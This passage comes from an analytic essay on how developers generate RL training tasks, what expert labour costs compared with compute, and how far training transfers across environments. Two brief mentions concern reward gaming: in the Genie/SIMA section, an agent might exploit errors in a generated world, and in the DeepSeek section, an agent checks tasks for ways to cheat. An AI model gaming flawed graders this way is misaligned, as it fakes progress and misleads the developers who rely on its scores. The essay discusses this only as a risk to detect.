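These gains are far larger than those of Gandhi and colleagues, though the models also started out much stronger. The scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of about 20 measurements taken on the test itself during training. This applies to all three methods, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Fan and colleagues think tasks based on a model's failures become less useful as the model improves, because it fails less often and in fewer ways.

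### One model sets and solves the problems

Claude Opus 5 is much stronger than the Qwen models it wrote tasks for. Absolute Zero, a 2025 project led by Andrew Zhao, dispensed with the stronger model and had one model write coding problems for itself. Take a short program that sorts a list and returns the second number. The model can set three kinds of problem with it:

- Given the program and the input [5, 2, 9], predict the output, which is 5.
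- Given the program and the output 5, find an input that produces it.
- Given several inputs and outputs, write the program.

A computer checks answers by running the code, so no person or judging model has to. When the model sets a problem, its reward is $1-\bar{p}$, where $\bar{p}$ is its average success rate on that problem. The reward is 0.75 for a problem that it solves one time in four, but 0 for one that it never solves. Training started from a single trivial program, yet the model did better on average in mathematics and coding than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. However, it had already learned from a great deal of human-written code in pretraining.

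Liu and colleagues extended the idea from single problems to whole environments, including games and simulated software that react to each move. One model writes an environment in Python, along with a hint, and then tries to solve the environment with and without the hint. The hint replaces PAIRED's antagonist:

$$r_D(e)=\bar{r}(e\mid h)-\bar{r}(e),$$

where $\bar{r}(e\mid h)$ is the average score with the hint $h$ and $\bar{r}(e)$ is the average without it. In one audio puzzle, the hint raised the score from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35. In another game, it raised the score from 0 to 1, so the regret was 1. But a game that the model never wins without help would be useless for GRPO, however good the hint is. In practice, regret therefore makes up only 40% of the designer's reward, and the rest depends on whether the model wins about half the time without the hint.

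The team trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights this way, and its average score on eight tests rose from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on 400 human-engineered environments, which also adjust their difficulty, gave 53.0, and training on a fixed set that the model had written in advance gave 51.4. Most of the improvement came on puzzles similar to the generated games, and scores on the AIME mathematics contests rose by only about one point.

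The model also needed human writing for ideas. In each round, it read passages from a collection of 15,000 web pages, forum posts and textbook extracts on mathematics and science. Without these passages, it kept writing nearly the same game. Its games then scored 0.04 on a diversity scale where 1 means that all environments are completely different, compared with 0.68 when it had the passages. Even with the passages, the model won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the environments late in training.

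### Generated worlds and robots

Environments written in code are a poor way to teach an agent what real places, such as kitchens, look like. DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a visual world frame by frame from a short text description, and the world responds as a person or agent moves through it. Genie 3 learned from training data how scenes change, so nobody has to build the world in a game engine. At its release, the worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes and allowed a limited range of actions.

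Genie 3 also has no grader. It can show what happens when an agent opens a door, but not whether opening the door was the goal. For SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games, DeepMind had its Gemini models propose tasks and estimate how well the agent did them. After learning from human play, the agent improved on these tasks without new demonstrations. DeepMind also tried this in Genie worlds. The scores are only as reliable as the model that assigns them, and an agent could learn to exploit errors in a generated world, such as an object that disappears when the agent looks away.

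In robotics, an environment can require a lot of human work even when the simulator already exists. Park, Margolis and Agrawal call this work environment shaping in their 2024 position paper, *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*. To train a four-legged robot to walk, for example, an engineer decides what the robot can sense and how its commands move its joints, adds a penalty for falling, and starts with flat ground before introducing stairs. Physics doesn't determine any of these choices, and engineers usually have to make them again for a new robot or task.

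Park and colleagues say that most practitioners leave the learning algorithm alone and adjust these other choices until the robot works. This is a good description of what supporters of the hand-engineering reading have in mind. But the paper concludes that researchers should automate the shaping, because otherwise RL won't scale to a wide range of robot tasks. It argues for a research program but doesn't show that the program will succeed.

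### Can a model certify a task that it can't solve?

The main limitation of all these pipelines is the need to confirm that each task is possible. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their filter limits how hard the tasks can be, because it discards every task that o3 fails 16 times. Some of those tasks are impossible, but others are hard tasks that a better model could learn from.

More compute raises this ceiling a little. If a model solves a sound task 1% of the time, a filter that allows 16 attempts keeps the task about 15% of the time, while DeepSeek's filter, which allows 100, keeps it 63% of the time. Both filters still discard sound tasks that the model never solves.

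One way around this is to choose tasks that are easier to check than to solve. DeepSeek's trip planner can check whether an itinerary is valid without being able to find one. A program can check a Lean proof that no existing model could have written, and the rules of chess determine the winner however strong the players are. Someone still has to know that a valid proof or itinerary exists, or risk wasting attempts on an impossible task.

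A model can also start from the answer and work backward, as when agents plant a bug in working code. For V3.2's search training, DeepSeek had an agent pick an obscure subject, research it and turn the findings into a question. Several other agents then tried to answer it. DeepSeek kept the question only if a checking agent confirmed the intended answer and found all of theirs wrong. This selected questions that the answering agents couldn't solve, which Gandhi and colleagues' filter would have removed.

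The evolved terminal tasks seem to exceed their solvers' abilities in a similar way. With larger changes per generation, the pass rates of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Tencent's own Hy4 eventually fell to zero, although each task still had a reference solution that passed. A working solution shows that the tests can be passed, but not that the description tells a solver everything the tests require. The Pylint task also had a working solution, but its tests rejected good fixes. When every model fails, it's hard to tell whether a task is too difficult or unfair.

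Working backward might even help with legal advice. A model could write a lease, hide a clause that lets the tenant leave without paying, and reward a memo that finds it. This would be cheap and would train a useful skill. But if the lease contained a second, better way out that the model never noticed, the reward would penalize a memo that recommended it instead. In software, running the code can expose some of these mistakes. There is no equivalent test for a lease, so a developer would probably still want a lawyer to read at least a sample.

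### What people still decide

In most of these projects, people no longer work on individual tasks. They still decide what the tasks are about, but they need to specify less and less detail. *K2-Horizon* takes some of its topics from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. *Agent-World* (2026) builds environments from databases that agents collect on the web and sorts them into more than 2,000 narrow categories. These sources describe human work, but nobody compiled them to train AI.

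People also improve the automatic checks. While developing their method, Fan and colleagues had reviewers read the environments that had passed, and added a criterion to the checks whenever the reviewers found a fault. They repeated this until the reviewers found no more. Each added criterion then applied to every later environment. Improving the checks this way is much cheaper than having a banker review each merger model, though it works best when the same faults recur.

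Choosing what a model practices may matter more than generating more practice. In *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a 2026 review of these methods, Jiaxin Zhang reports that the average score in *Agent-World* roughly doubled with the first few hundred environments and then leveled off. If that is typical, a developer can't improve a model indefinitely by running the same generator for longer, and a person or program has to identify what the environments are missing.

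Finally, people write the tests that show whether training on generated tasks works. The 7-billion-weight model in *Endless Terminals* improved by 42.6 points on the paper's own generated tasks but gained almost nothing on a test made by other people. Zhang adds that few projects measure how closely their generated tasks resemble the tests they report, so some published gains may partly reflect practice on similar material.

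### How far laboratories rely on models

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a paper on training small models with simulated tools, notes that the reports on Qwen 3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two other models all describe synthetic data as central to the models' agent training. None of the developers released the data or explained in detail how they made it.

DeepSeek published a breakdown of the 85,267 agent tasks for V3.2. Models wrote the prompts for about 64% of them, but only the 4,417 general tasks, or 5%, also had a synthetic environment. The other tasks used real search engines, code repositories and programming tools, which people had built for other purposes.

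By September 2026, DeepSeek had gone further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how the company trained the model itself to construct tasks, rewarding it when they were difficult and free of serious flaws. For coding tasks, one agent designs the assignment and another builds it. Several more attempt it, another looks for errors and ways to cheat, and another fixes them. DeepSeek used no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all of its gains in post-training to better data and environments. It says the model's ability to construct tasks is still "far from perfect."

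Much of the raw material still comes from people. DeepSeek's employees and outside partners use the model in their daily work and can choose to share their sessions. The pipeline copies the software that appears in these sessions and turns reported failures into new tasks. A complaint about a badly filled-in form can become a training environment without anyone writing a prompt or a rubric. DeepSeek also learns from the complaint where the model fails at work people want done, which would be hard to learn from a generator alone.

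The leading American developers publish much less about how they make their tasks. If Foody is right that some of them buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor alone, those developers don't yet think their own models can replace the people who write tasks.

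## What expert labor and compute cost, and why they scale differently

AI developers spend a lot on training tasks but far more on computing. The gap is very wide across a company's whole budget and much narrower for a single task. The two costs also scale differently, and the dispute over the bitter lesson depends partly on that difference.

### Company budgets

The best figures from the sellers' side are for Mercor. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of this came from AI model developers, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

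Among the buyers, Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, which a US company files before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to estimate how much of the company's computing went to serving customers and how much to research. Barber and Denain cite a projection for OpenAI.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
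|---|---|---|
| AI developers' payments to Mercor | $559 million | First half of 2026 |
| Anthropic on RL environments, as reportedly discussed | Over $1 billion | The year from September 2025 |
| Anthropic on all computing | $8.95 billion | First half of 2026 |
| Anthropic on computing for training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion (estimate) | First half of 2026 |
| OpenAI on computing for research and development | About $19 billion (projection) | 2026 |

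Mercor's AI-developer customers together paid it about a sixteenth of what Anthropic alone spent on computing. Anthropic's computing bill is also growing very fast. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic spent another $9.86 billion in the third quarter.

Mercor has competitors. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts Surge AI's annual revenue at close to $1 billion and counts more than 35 new companies that sell environments. Developers also employ task writers directly. Suppose spending on expert work totals $5 billion a year, which is a guess. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing plus Anthropic's, at its first-half pace, is about $31 billion a year. Expert work would then equal about 16% of that, and a smaller share if research computing at Google, Meta and xAI were included.

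Anthropic's spending on environments may be falling relative to its spending on computing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, so the $1 billion it discussed spending on environments that September would have been about a quarter of that. The same $1 billion a year would be about 8% of what it was spending on research computing in early 2026. But the two computing figures may not cover quite the same things, and how much Anthropic actually spent on environments isn't public.

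The filing doesn't seem to give a separate figure for what Anthropic spends on data. Tom's Hardware divides the company's main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Purchases of tasks presumably count as research and development, which R&D World puts at $9.74 billion for the half-year. Subtracting the $5.93 billion for computing leaves $3.8 billion, which also has to cover researchers' pay. That makes $3.8 billion an upper limit on Anthropic's data spending in those six months, and the real figure is probably far lower.

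OpenAI's accounts are even less helpful. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion and that close to half of this went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic, but they give no total. They say it has bought hundreds of copied websites at about $20,000 each. Even 500 would cost only $10 million, so most of the data spending must go to tasks and the people who write them.

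### Checking Mercor's numbers

At the two figures Foody gave in the Sequoia Capital talk, 50,000 tasks a month for a leading developer and $2,000 for a legal task, a developer would spend $100 million a month. One such customer would have accounted for almost all of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, which averaged $102 million a month. By June, revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion, or $167 million a month, still less than the $200 million that two such customers would have paid.

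Counting hours leads to a similar conclusion. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, according to Foody, and his example of a $1,500 task took ten hours. One customer buying 150,000 such tasks in a quarter would use 1.5 million hours. Two such customers would use 3 million, more than the whole network supplied.

So the two claims can't both be true of several typical customers. The most likely explanation is that most of the 50,000 tasks cost much less than $2,000. If two developers each bought 50,000 tasks a month and together provided all of Mercor's revenue from AI developers, the average price would be about $930 per task. Some of the tasks may also come from Mercor's existing catalogue and so take no new hours of work.

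These figures also suggest roughly what the experts earn. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $409 million. Revenue was growing, so Mercor probably paid out more than half of this in the second quarter, or at least $82 an hour on average. The average can't be above $164, even if Mercor paid out everything in that quarter. A lawyer on $150 an hour is probably near the top of the scale. At about 500 working hours a quarter, the 2.5 million hours equal the work of 5,000 full-time people, roughly the size of a very large law firm.

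### The cost of a single task

Expert work makes up a much larger share of the cost of one task. Take the usual price range of $200 to $2,000 and the estimate by Erdil and colleagues of $2,400 in computing over five training runs. For a task with price $p$, the share that pays for the task is

$$\frac{p}{p+2400},$$

which is 8% for a $200 task and 45% for a $2,000 one. If the seller passes on two-thirds of the price, as Mercor does, the expert's own pay is between 5% and 30% of the total.

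This share is higher than in company budgets partly because those budgets include pretraining, failed experiments and employees' own use of the models. It also depends on how compute is priced. Erdil and colleagues used $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4 in August 2025. They argue that a developer that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell tokens at that price. This is reasonable for a company short of chips, and Anthropic states in its filing that customers want more compute than it has.

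The cash cost is probably much lower, though. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If training tokens cost 15% of Grok 4's price, five runs would cost $360 instead of $2,400, and the share that pays for the task would rise to between 36% and 85%.

Erdil and colleagues use their estimate to argue that cheap tasks are a false economy. If a task is broken and the model learns nothing from it, the developer loses the computing as well as the price. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that are sound and $c$ the computing spent on each task. The cost per sound task is then

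$$\frac{p+c}{q}.$$

Suppose 90% of $2,000 tasks are sound and each task also requires $2,400 of computing. Each sound task then costs $4,400/0.9, or about $4,900. With the same computing cost, $200 tasks are the better buy only if at least 53% of them are sound. Websites written by language models, on which an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks, would narrowly miss that threshold. If computing costs $360 per task instead, only 21% of the $200 tasks need to be sound.

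A developer can also avoid much of the waste by trying a task before using it. At Erdil and colleagues' prices, 16 trial attempts cost $120. These attempts reveal most impossible tasks, but not subtler faults like the one in the Pylint task. The formula leaves out the harm such faults do to the model. Erdil and colleagues are probably right that a leading developer should pay for careful checking, but careful checking doesn't require an expert to write each task by hand.

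They predicted in August 2025 that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and increasingly abandon tasks generated by programs. Prices have come fairly close to that level, at least for Mercor's legal work. The prediction about program-generated tasks looks wrong so far, since DeepSeek now trains its own models to construct tasks.

### Why the two inputs grow differently

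Sutton's main premise is that computing gets cheaper over time. Lawyers' fees don't fall with it, so expert work would become a growing share of the cost if nothing else changed. Suppose computing becomes 30% cheaper each year while fees rise 3%. After five years, the $2,400 of computing for a task would cost about $400 and the $2,000 in expert fees would rise to about $2,300, increasing the experts' share of the total from 45% to 85%.

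However, developers have used the savings to train on longer attempts. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the length of a model's attempts was growing fivefold each year. At that rate, the computing cost per task grows 3.5-fold a year even after the 30% discount. This can't last long, but while it does, the share of spending that goes to experts falls. Chip prices also don't always fall when a developer needs them to. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Sacra reports that it cost more than the computing Anthropic had ordered in advance.

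In the short run, a developer can probably add experts such as lawyers faster than chips, because advance orders make computing slow to adjust. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts he lists. Kourabi and Patel report that contracts with experts typically last three months or more. Mercor doubled its annualized revenue between January and June.

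Quality is harder to add. One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is, and another said this difficulty was what limited the company's revenue. Supervisors have to motivate contractors and make sure they aren't having a chatbot write the task. Chips of the same model do the same arithmetic, so a developer can install another 10,000 without this kind of supervision. The people who are best at this work may also be rare, since they need to know a profession and have a good sense of where the newest models fail. One interviewee said the best candidates have created tests of AI models that other people use.

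Tasks also stop being useful once models master them. If a developer has 50,000 tasks at $2,000 each and its models master half of them in a year, it has to spend $50 million to replace them. The replacements have to be harder, so each probably takes more hours. Chips become outdated too, but until then the developer can use them for any task, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

A developer can use the same chips for law and for tax, but it has to buy the tasks for each field separately. Mercor's partner trained GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks, or about 600 for each of three fields. At $2,000 a task, that is $1.2 million per field. Covering a thousand fields this way would cost $1.2 billion, close to what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in one year. That would be only a start, because the trained GLM 4.7 still failed nearly three-quarters of the law tasks. The number of fields a developer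 needs to buy tasks for depends on how well skills carry over between them.

Expert work scales better than you would expect from hourly wages, partly because developers can reuse what it produces. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as a one-time purchase that developers reuse for later models, writing new tasks when a model masters the old ones. A $20,000 copy that supports 200 tasks adds only $100 to the cost of each task. OpenAI and others also reuse records of past attempts in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final post-training.

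Resale spreads the cost of tasks too. Foody says Mercor has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in ready-made tasks, which newer laboratories tend to buy. Buyers also push prices down. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and wants many of them to compete. OpenAI is building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins, though this can save at most about a third of Mercor's price, before counting the team's own costs.

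Models also do a growing part of the experts' work. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) quotes Foody's claim that Mercor now spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, which don't include pay for the experts it hires as contractors. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. According to 茄子, the company expects 56% by 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors, down from about two-thirds. This suggests that Mercor expects to need fewer expert hours per dollar of sales, although the company was raising money when it made the forecast, and part of the rise might come from selling the same tasks more often.

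### More computing on the same tasks

Since tasks and computing grow so differently, it matters how far a developer can get by adding only one of them. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks and trains on them for longer and longer. The score on new tasks of the same kind rises quickly at first. Later, the model passes most of the tasks it can learn from, and the score levels off. A simple formula for this is

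$$R(C)=R_0+(A-R_0)\,\frac{C}{C+C_{\text{half}}}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the score before training, $C$ is spending on compute, $A$ is the ceiling the score approaches, and $C_{\text{half}}$ is the spending needed for half of the possible gain. New tasks raise $A$ because they teach things that the old ones don't.

To see what follows, take some invented numbers. The model starts at 10%. With 1,000 tasks the ceiling is 50%, and each doubling of the number of tasks raises it by 8 points. A task costs $1,000, and reaching the halfway point takes another $1,000 of computing per task. The developer divides a fixed budget between tasks and computing:

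| Total budget | 1,000 tasks | 2,000 tasks | 4,000 tasks | 8,000 tasks | 16,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 45.0 | **46.0** | 38.0 | 10.0 | too expensive |
| $32 million | 48.8 | 55.0 | **59.0** | 58.0 | 46.0 |
| $128 million | 49.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 70.0 | **73.0** |

For example, 4,000 tasks cost $4 million and have a ceiling of 66%. A $32 million budget leaves $28 million for compute. The score starts at 10% and gets halfway to the ceiling with $4 million of compute, so with $28 million it reaches $10+56\times28/(28+4)=59$%.

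Raising the budget from $8 million to $128 million adds less than 5 points if the developer stays at 1,000 tasks, but 27 points if it buys the best number of tasks for each budget. With $8 million, 4,000 tasks give a worse result than 1,000 because too little money is left for training on them. Tasks and computing are therefore complements, as Erdil and colleagues argue, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. In these examples, the best results come from spending between an eighth and a quarter of the budget on tasks.

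The result depends heavily on the assumption of 8 points per doubling. If a doubling raised the ceiling by only 2 points, the best score for $128 million would be about 53, hardly better than the 49.7 from the original 1,000 tasks. The developer would then do better to look for a different kind of task or a better base model. The evidence on how much extra tasks help is mixed. Adding filtered tasks kept helping in Ye and colleagues' software experiments, but the gains in *Agent-World* soon leveled off.

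### Published curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested the ceiling part of this model in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (the ScaleRL study). They used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare ways of running RL, mostly on mathematics problems. An S-shaped curve fitted their results well, and the formula above is a simple case of that curve. By fitting it to the early part of a run, they could predict the rest, including for one run of 100,000 chip-hours.

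Many popular adjustments to the method, such as how to normalize rewards or order the problems, mostly changed how fast the score approached the ceiling. A few changes raised the ceiling. Larger models reached higher scores, and using more precise numbers in the last calculation of the model's network raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 without new problems. A developer whose training has leveled off therefore may not need more experts. The study supports the idea of a ceiling, but it didn't test how much new tasks raise it.

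The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about RL. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he compares how much information a model receives from pretraining and from RL. In pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits. In RL, a pass-or-fail grade provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, and the first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem. Per token, RL on these problems therefore provides at least 36,000 times less information than pretraining. For the tasks Erdil and colleagues have in mind, with 500,000 tokens per attempt, the factor is 1.5 million.

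This helps explain why compute makes up so much of a task's cost, and suggests another reason to pay for a good grader. A rubric with 100 possible scores provides up to 6.6 bits per attempt, compared with up to 1 bit for a pass or fail grade. Bits are a crude measure of value, though. Learning whether a merger model balances may be more useful than learning thousands of details about which word comes next on a web page.

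Ord also estimated the returns to RL from OpenAI's published charts for its models o1 and o3. Letting a trained model think for longer can improve its answers. On the AIME contest problems, using 100 times as much compute for thinking raised a model's score from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that getting the same improvement from RL would take about 10,000 times as much training. If that held generally, RL would soon become too expensive to scale much further.

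Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, accepts much of his analysis but argues that the data on RL scaling are thin and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Developers' behavior since then is more consistent with the reply. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and attribute 18 months of improvement to post-training alone. Anthropic's compute for training and research grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, although the published figures don't show how much of that was RL.

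Some of the early gains may have been unusually cheap because RL started from a very small base. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was using only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. At that level, a team can increase RL twentyfold before it costs as much as pretraining. After that, each doubling is a major expense, and Ord's concern becomes more serious.

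None of these results separates the effect of more compute from that of more or better tasks, because the developers increased both at once. One way to separate them would be to train copies of the same model with equal compute but different numbers of expert tasks. No leading developer seems to have published such an experiment.

### The text nobody paid for

All of these figures leave out the largest human contribution, the text used in pretraining. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel, 2025) estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write that text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at very low wages, writing the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

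V3-Base, the model behind DeepSeek-R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. People writing 1,000 words an hour would need roughly 11 billion hours to produce that much text. At $5 an hour, this would cost about $55 billion, nearly three times what Anthropic spent on computing in the first nine months of 2026. At their pace in the second quarter, Mercor's experts would need about 1,100 years to do the work.

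This is a replacement cost, and no developer would pay it. Much of the text is repetitive or of little use, and a company that had to commission every word would order far less. Kandpal and Raffel also argue that the people who wrote the text deserve compensation. Their estimate still shows how much pretraining depended on human work that cost developers very little. Developers who buy rubrics and simulated law firms are paying something like the full price of human knowledge for the first time, so their dependence on people looks newer than it is.

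The early growth of language models is a poor guide to what happens next. Developers could increase pretraining data a thousandfold mainly by collecting more of what already existed, so they spent mostly on computing. For each extra graded financial model of a merger, they have to pay a banker or find a cheaper method that is almost as good.

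## Does training on built tasks transfer, and how much progress is data?

A developer that pays bankers for financial models of mergers will also have to pay lawyers, nurses and tax advisers for their own tasks, unless training an AI on tasks from one field improves its work in the others. Progress looks like hand-engineering if every skill needs its own tasks, and like general learning if a limited set of tasks also improves work that nobody wrote tasks for. In the second case, the experts' fees are closer to a one-time cost.

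Transfer can be nearby or distant. If a model practices on some customer complaints and gets better at handling new ones at the same company, the transfer is nearby. If it also gets better at grading coursework, with different software and rules, the transfer is distant. Studies from 2026 find plenty of nearby transfer. Their results conflict on distant transfer, which seems weak in small models and may be much stronger in large ones.

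### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used five simple text environments. In WebShop the model shops online, in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, in TextCraft it makes items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. They trained a copy of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights in one environment and tested it in all five. The table shows the change in its score, in points out of 100, with the training environment in bold:

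| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

On average, training in one environment raised the score there by 41.5 points and in the others by 3.4 points. Fifteen of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments went up, but about 60% of the net gain came from BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step. Some of that gain may just come from learning to act properly in any environment. Transfer to harder tasks within the same environment was much stronger. Training only on the easier WebShop tasks raised the score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

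The model's largest gain in an unfamiliar environment came in WebShop after training on SearchQA. Before training, it tended to paste a shopper's whole request into the search bar, and SearchQA may have taught it to search for the key details instead. Its largest loss was also in WebShop, after training on BabyAI, where it may have learned to rely on a list of valid actions that WebShop doesn't provide.

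A gain of 3.4 points is much smaller than the direct gain of 41.5, but if it held in each of 100 other fields, the total would be about eight times the direct gain. That estimate is optimistic, because the next environment would probably teach many of the same general habits, so the gains wouldn't keep adding up.

Training in one environment can also make a model worse in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights separately in each of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. In their main comparison, training raised the success rate in the training environment by an average of 36 points. It lowered the rate in all 12 tests in other environments, by an average of 4.4 points.

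The two studies got opposite results from the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the Qwen model's WebShop score by 5.7 points and lowered the Llama model's by 7.8. The models, their earlier training and the scoring all differed, so it's hard to say why. At the least, transfer isn't a fixed property of an environment that a seller could advertise.

Liu and colleagues also compared how much training in each environment hurt performance in the others. Training in SciWorld lowered scores elsewhere by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.7 for Sokoban, 4.7 for WebShop and 6.7 for ALFWorld. Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved other skills better than ALFWorld, a simulated home, which is an inconvenient result for companies that sell realistic environments. Liu and colleagues suspect that the size of the drop depends on how much information the model has to sort through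 and how far ahead it has to plan.

Liu and colleagues tested the first idea by adding irrelevant text to what the model saw. During a household chore, for example, it might read that a nearby monitor is showing a shopping page. This improved the combined score in unfamiliar environments by 6% to 43% in all six comparisons. After training in WebShop with these distractions, the model succeeded at 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 17.0% after ordinary WebShop training and 21.9% before either kind of training. They acknowledge that four environments are too few to settle the explanation. But adding distractions costs almost nothing, and experts don't have to write them.

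Developers normally train models in many environments, so they may not need much transfer between any two. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. These results suggest that models can accumulate skills, but someone still has to supply an environment for each one.

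### Larger models and office work

Distant transfer looks better in a large model that practiced office work. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion weights, on 1,000 tasks in Surge AI's simulated customer-support business, a shop for computer parts called Corecraft. It went through the tasks once, with 16 attempts at each. They then tested it on new Corecraft tasks and on tests made by other people:

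| Test | What it involves | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Corecraft tasks | Same business and tools | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service at another shop | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| BFCL Parallel | Calling several tools at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The retail result shows transfer to similar tasks. Toolathlon is less similar to the training tasks, since it includes managing software deployments and grading coursework. The model's gain on Toolathlon was 60% of its gain on new Corecraft tasks, whereas the equivalent figure for Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model was 8%. The tests differ in difficulty, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is large. The model passed 19 of the 108 Toolathlon tasks in all three runs, up from 10.

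Most of this is probably skill at using software. In Corecraft, even leading models often mistake the first ten search results for the complete list. A model that learns to request the next ten will do better in almost any office program. The trained GLM 4.6 also averaged 33 turns on Toolathlon, up from 28. None of this shows that learning about computer parts helps with contracts.

Surge and Mercor both sell environments, and Mercor claims a similar Toolathlon gain from its own tasks in law and other fields. Mehta and colleagues credit expert rubrics and realistic work for the transfer, but they left a comparison with a cruder environment to future work. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) presents the same results as support for expert rubrics, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

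Training on tasks written by models can transfer too. DeepSeek found this on three outside tests of tool use, which used tools its model had not practiced with. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters practiced on synthetic tasks with simulated tools and also improved on τ²-Bench and a version of BFCL. Experts therefore don't seem necessary for this kind of transfer, though each task they write may produce more of it.

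It's less clear whether training on coding tasks is enough. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, RL on code and search alone brought no such gain, but Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that RL on a very large set of coding tasks also improved other agent work, mathematics and general reasoning. DeepSeek's code-and-search model was a separately trained version, so other differences may have affected its result. If Xiaomi's finding holds up, it supports the view that expert data is one more input that money buys, because coding tasks are the cheapest realistic tasks to produce in bulk.

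### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

A more demanding test of distant transfer would use environments that resemble nothing in training. ARC-AGI-3, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, tries to come close to this. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal before planning. People can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the games leave out the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on.

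When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the same standard harness. ARC Prize keeps the games used for this score mostly private, so memorizing published games can't explain it.

Training on similar games might explain Astra's score. Anyone can play the public games, and ARC Prize has counted over 1,000,000 plays. Models can also write endless turn-based games of their own, as the Qwen model in *SPADE* did. ARC Prize's report doesn't cover what OpenAI trained Astra on, and no public account seems to settle the question. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, the score shows transfer to similar tasks, like GLM 4.6's gain on new Corecraft tasks. If OpenAI trained it only on code, mathematics and office work, the transfer is very distant and hard to reconcile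 with the hand-engineering reading.

Either way, the rise shows that a model can now work out the rules of games it hasn't seen. Developers changed their base models, tasks and computing between March and September, so we can't tell from it which input was responsible.

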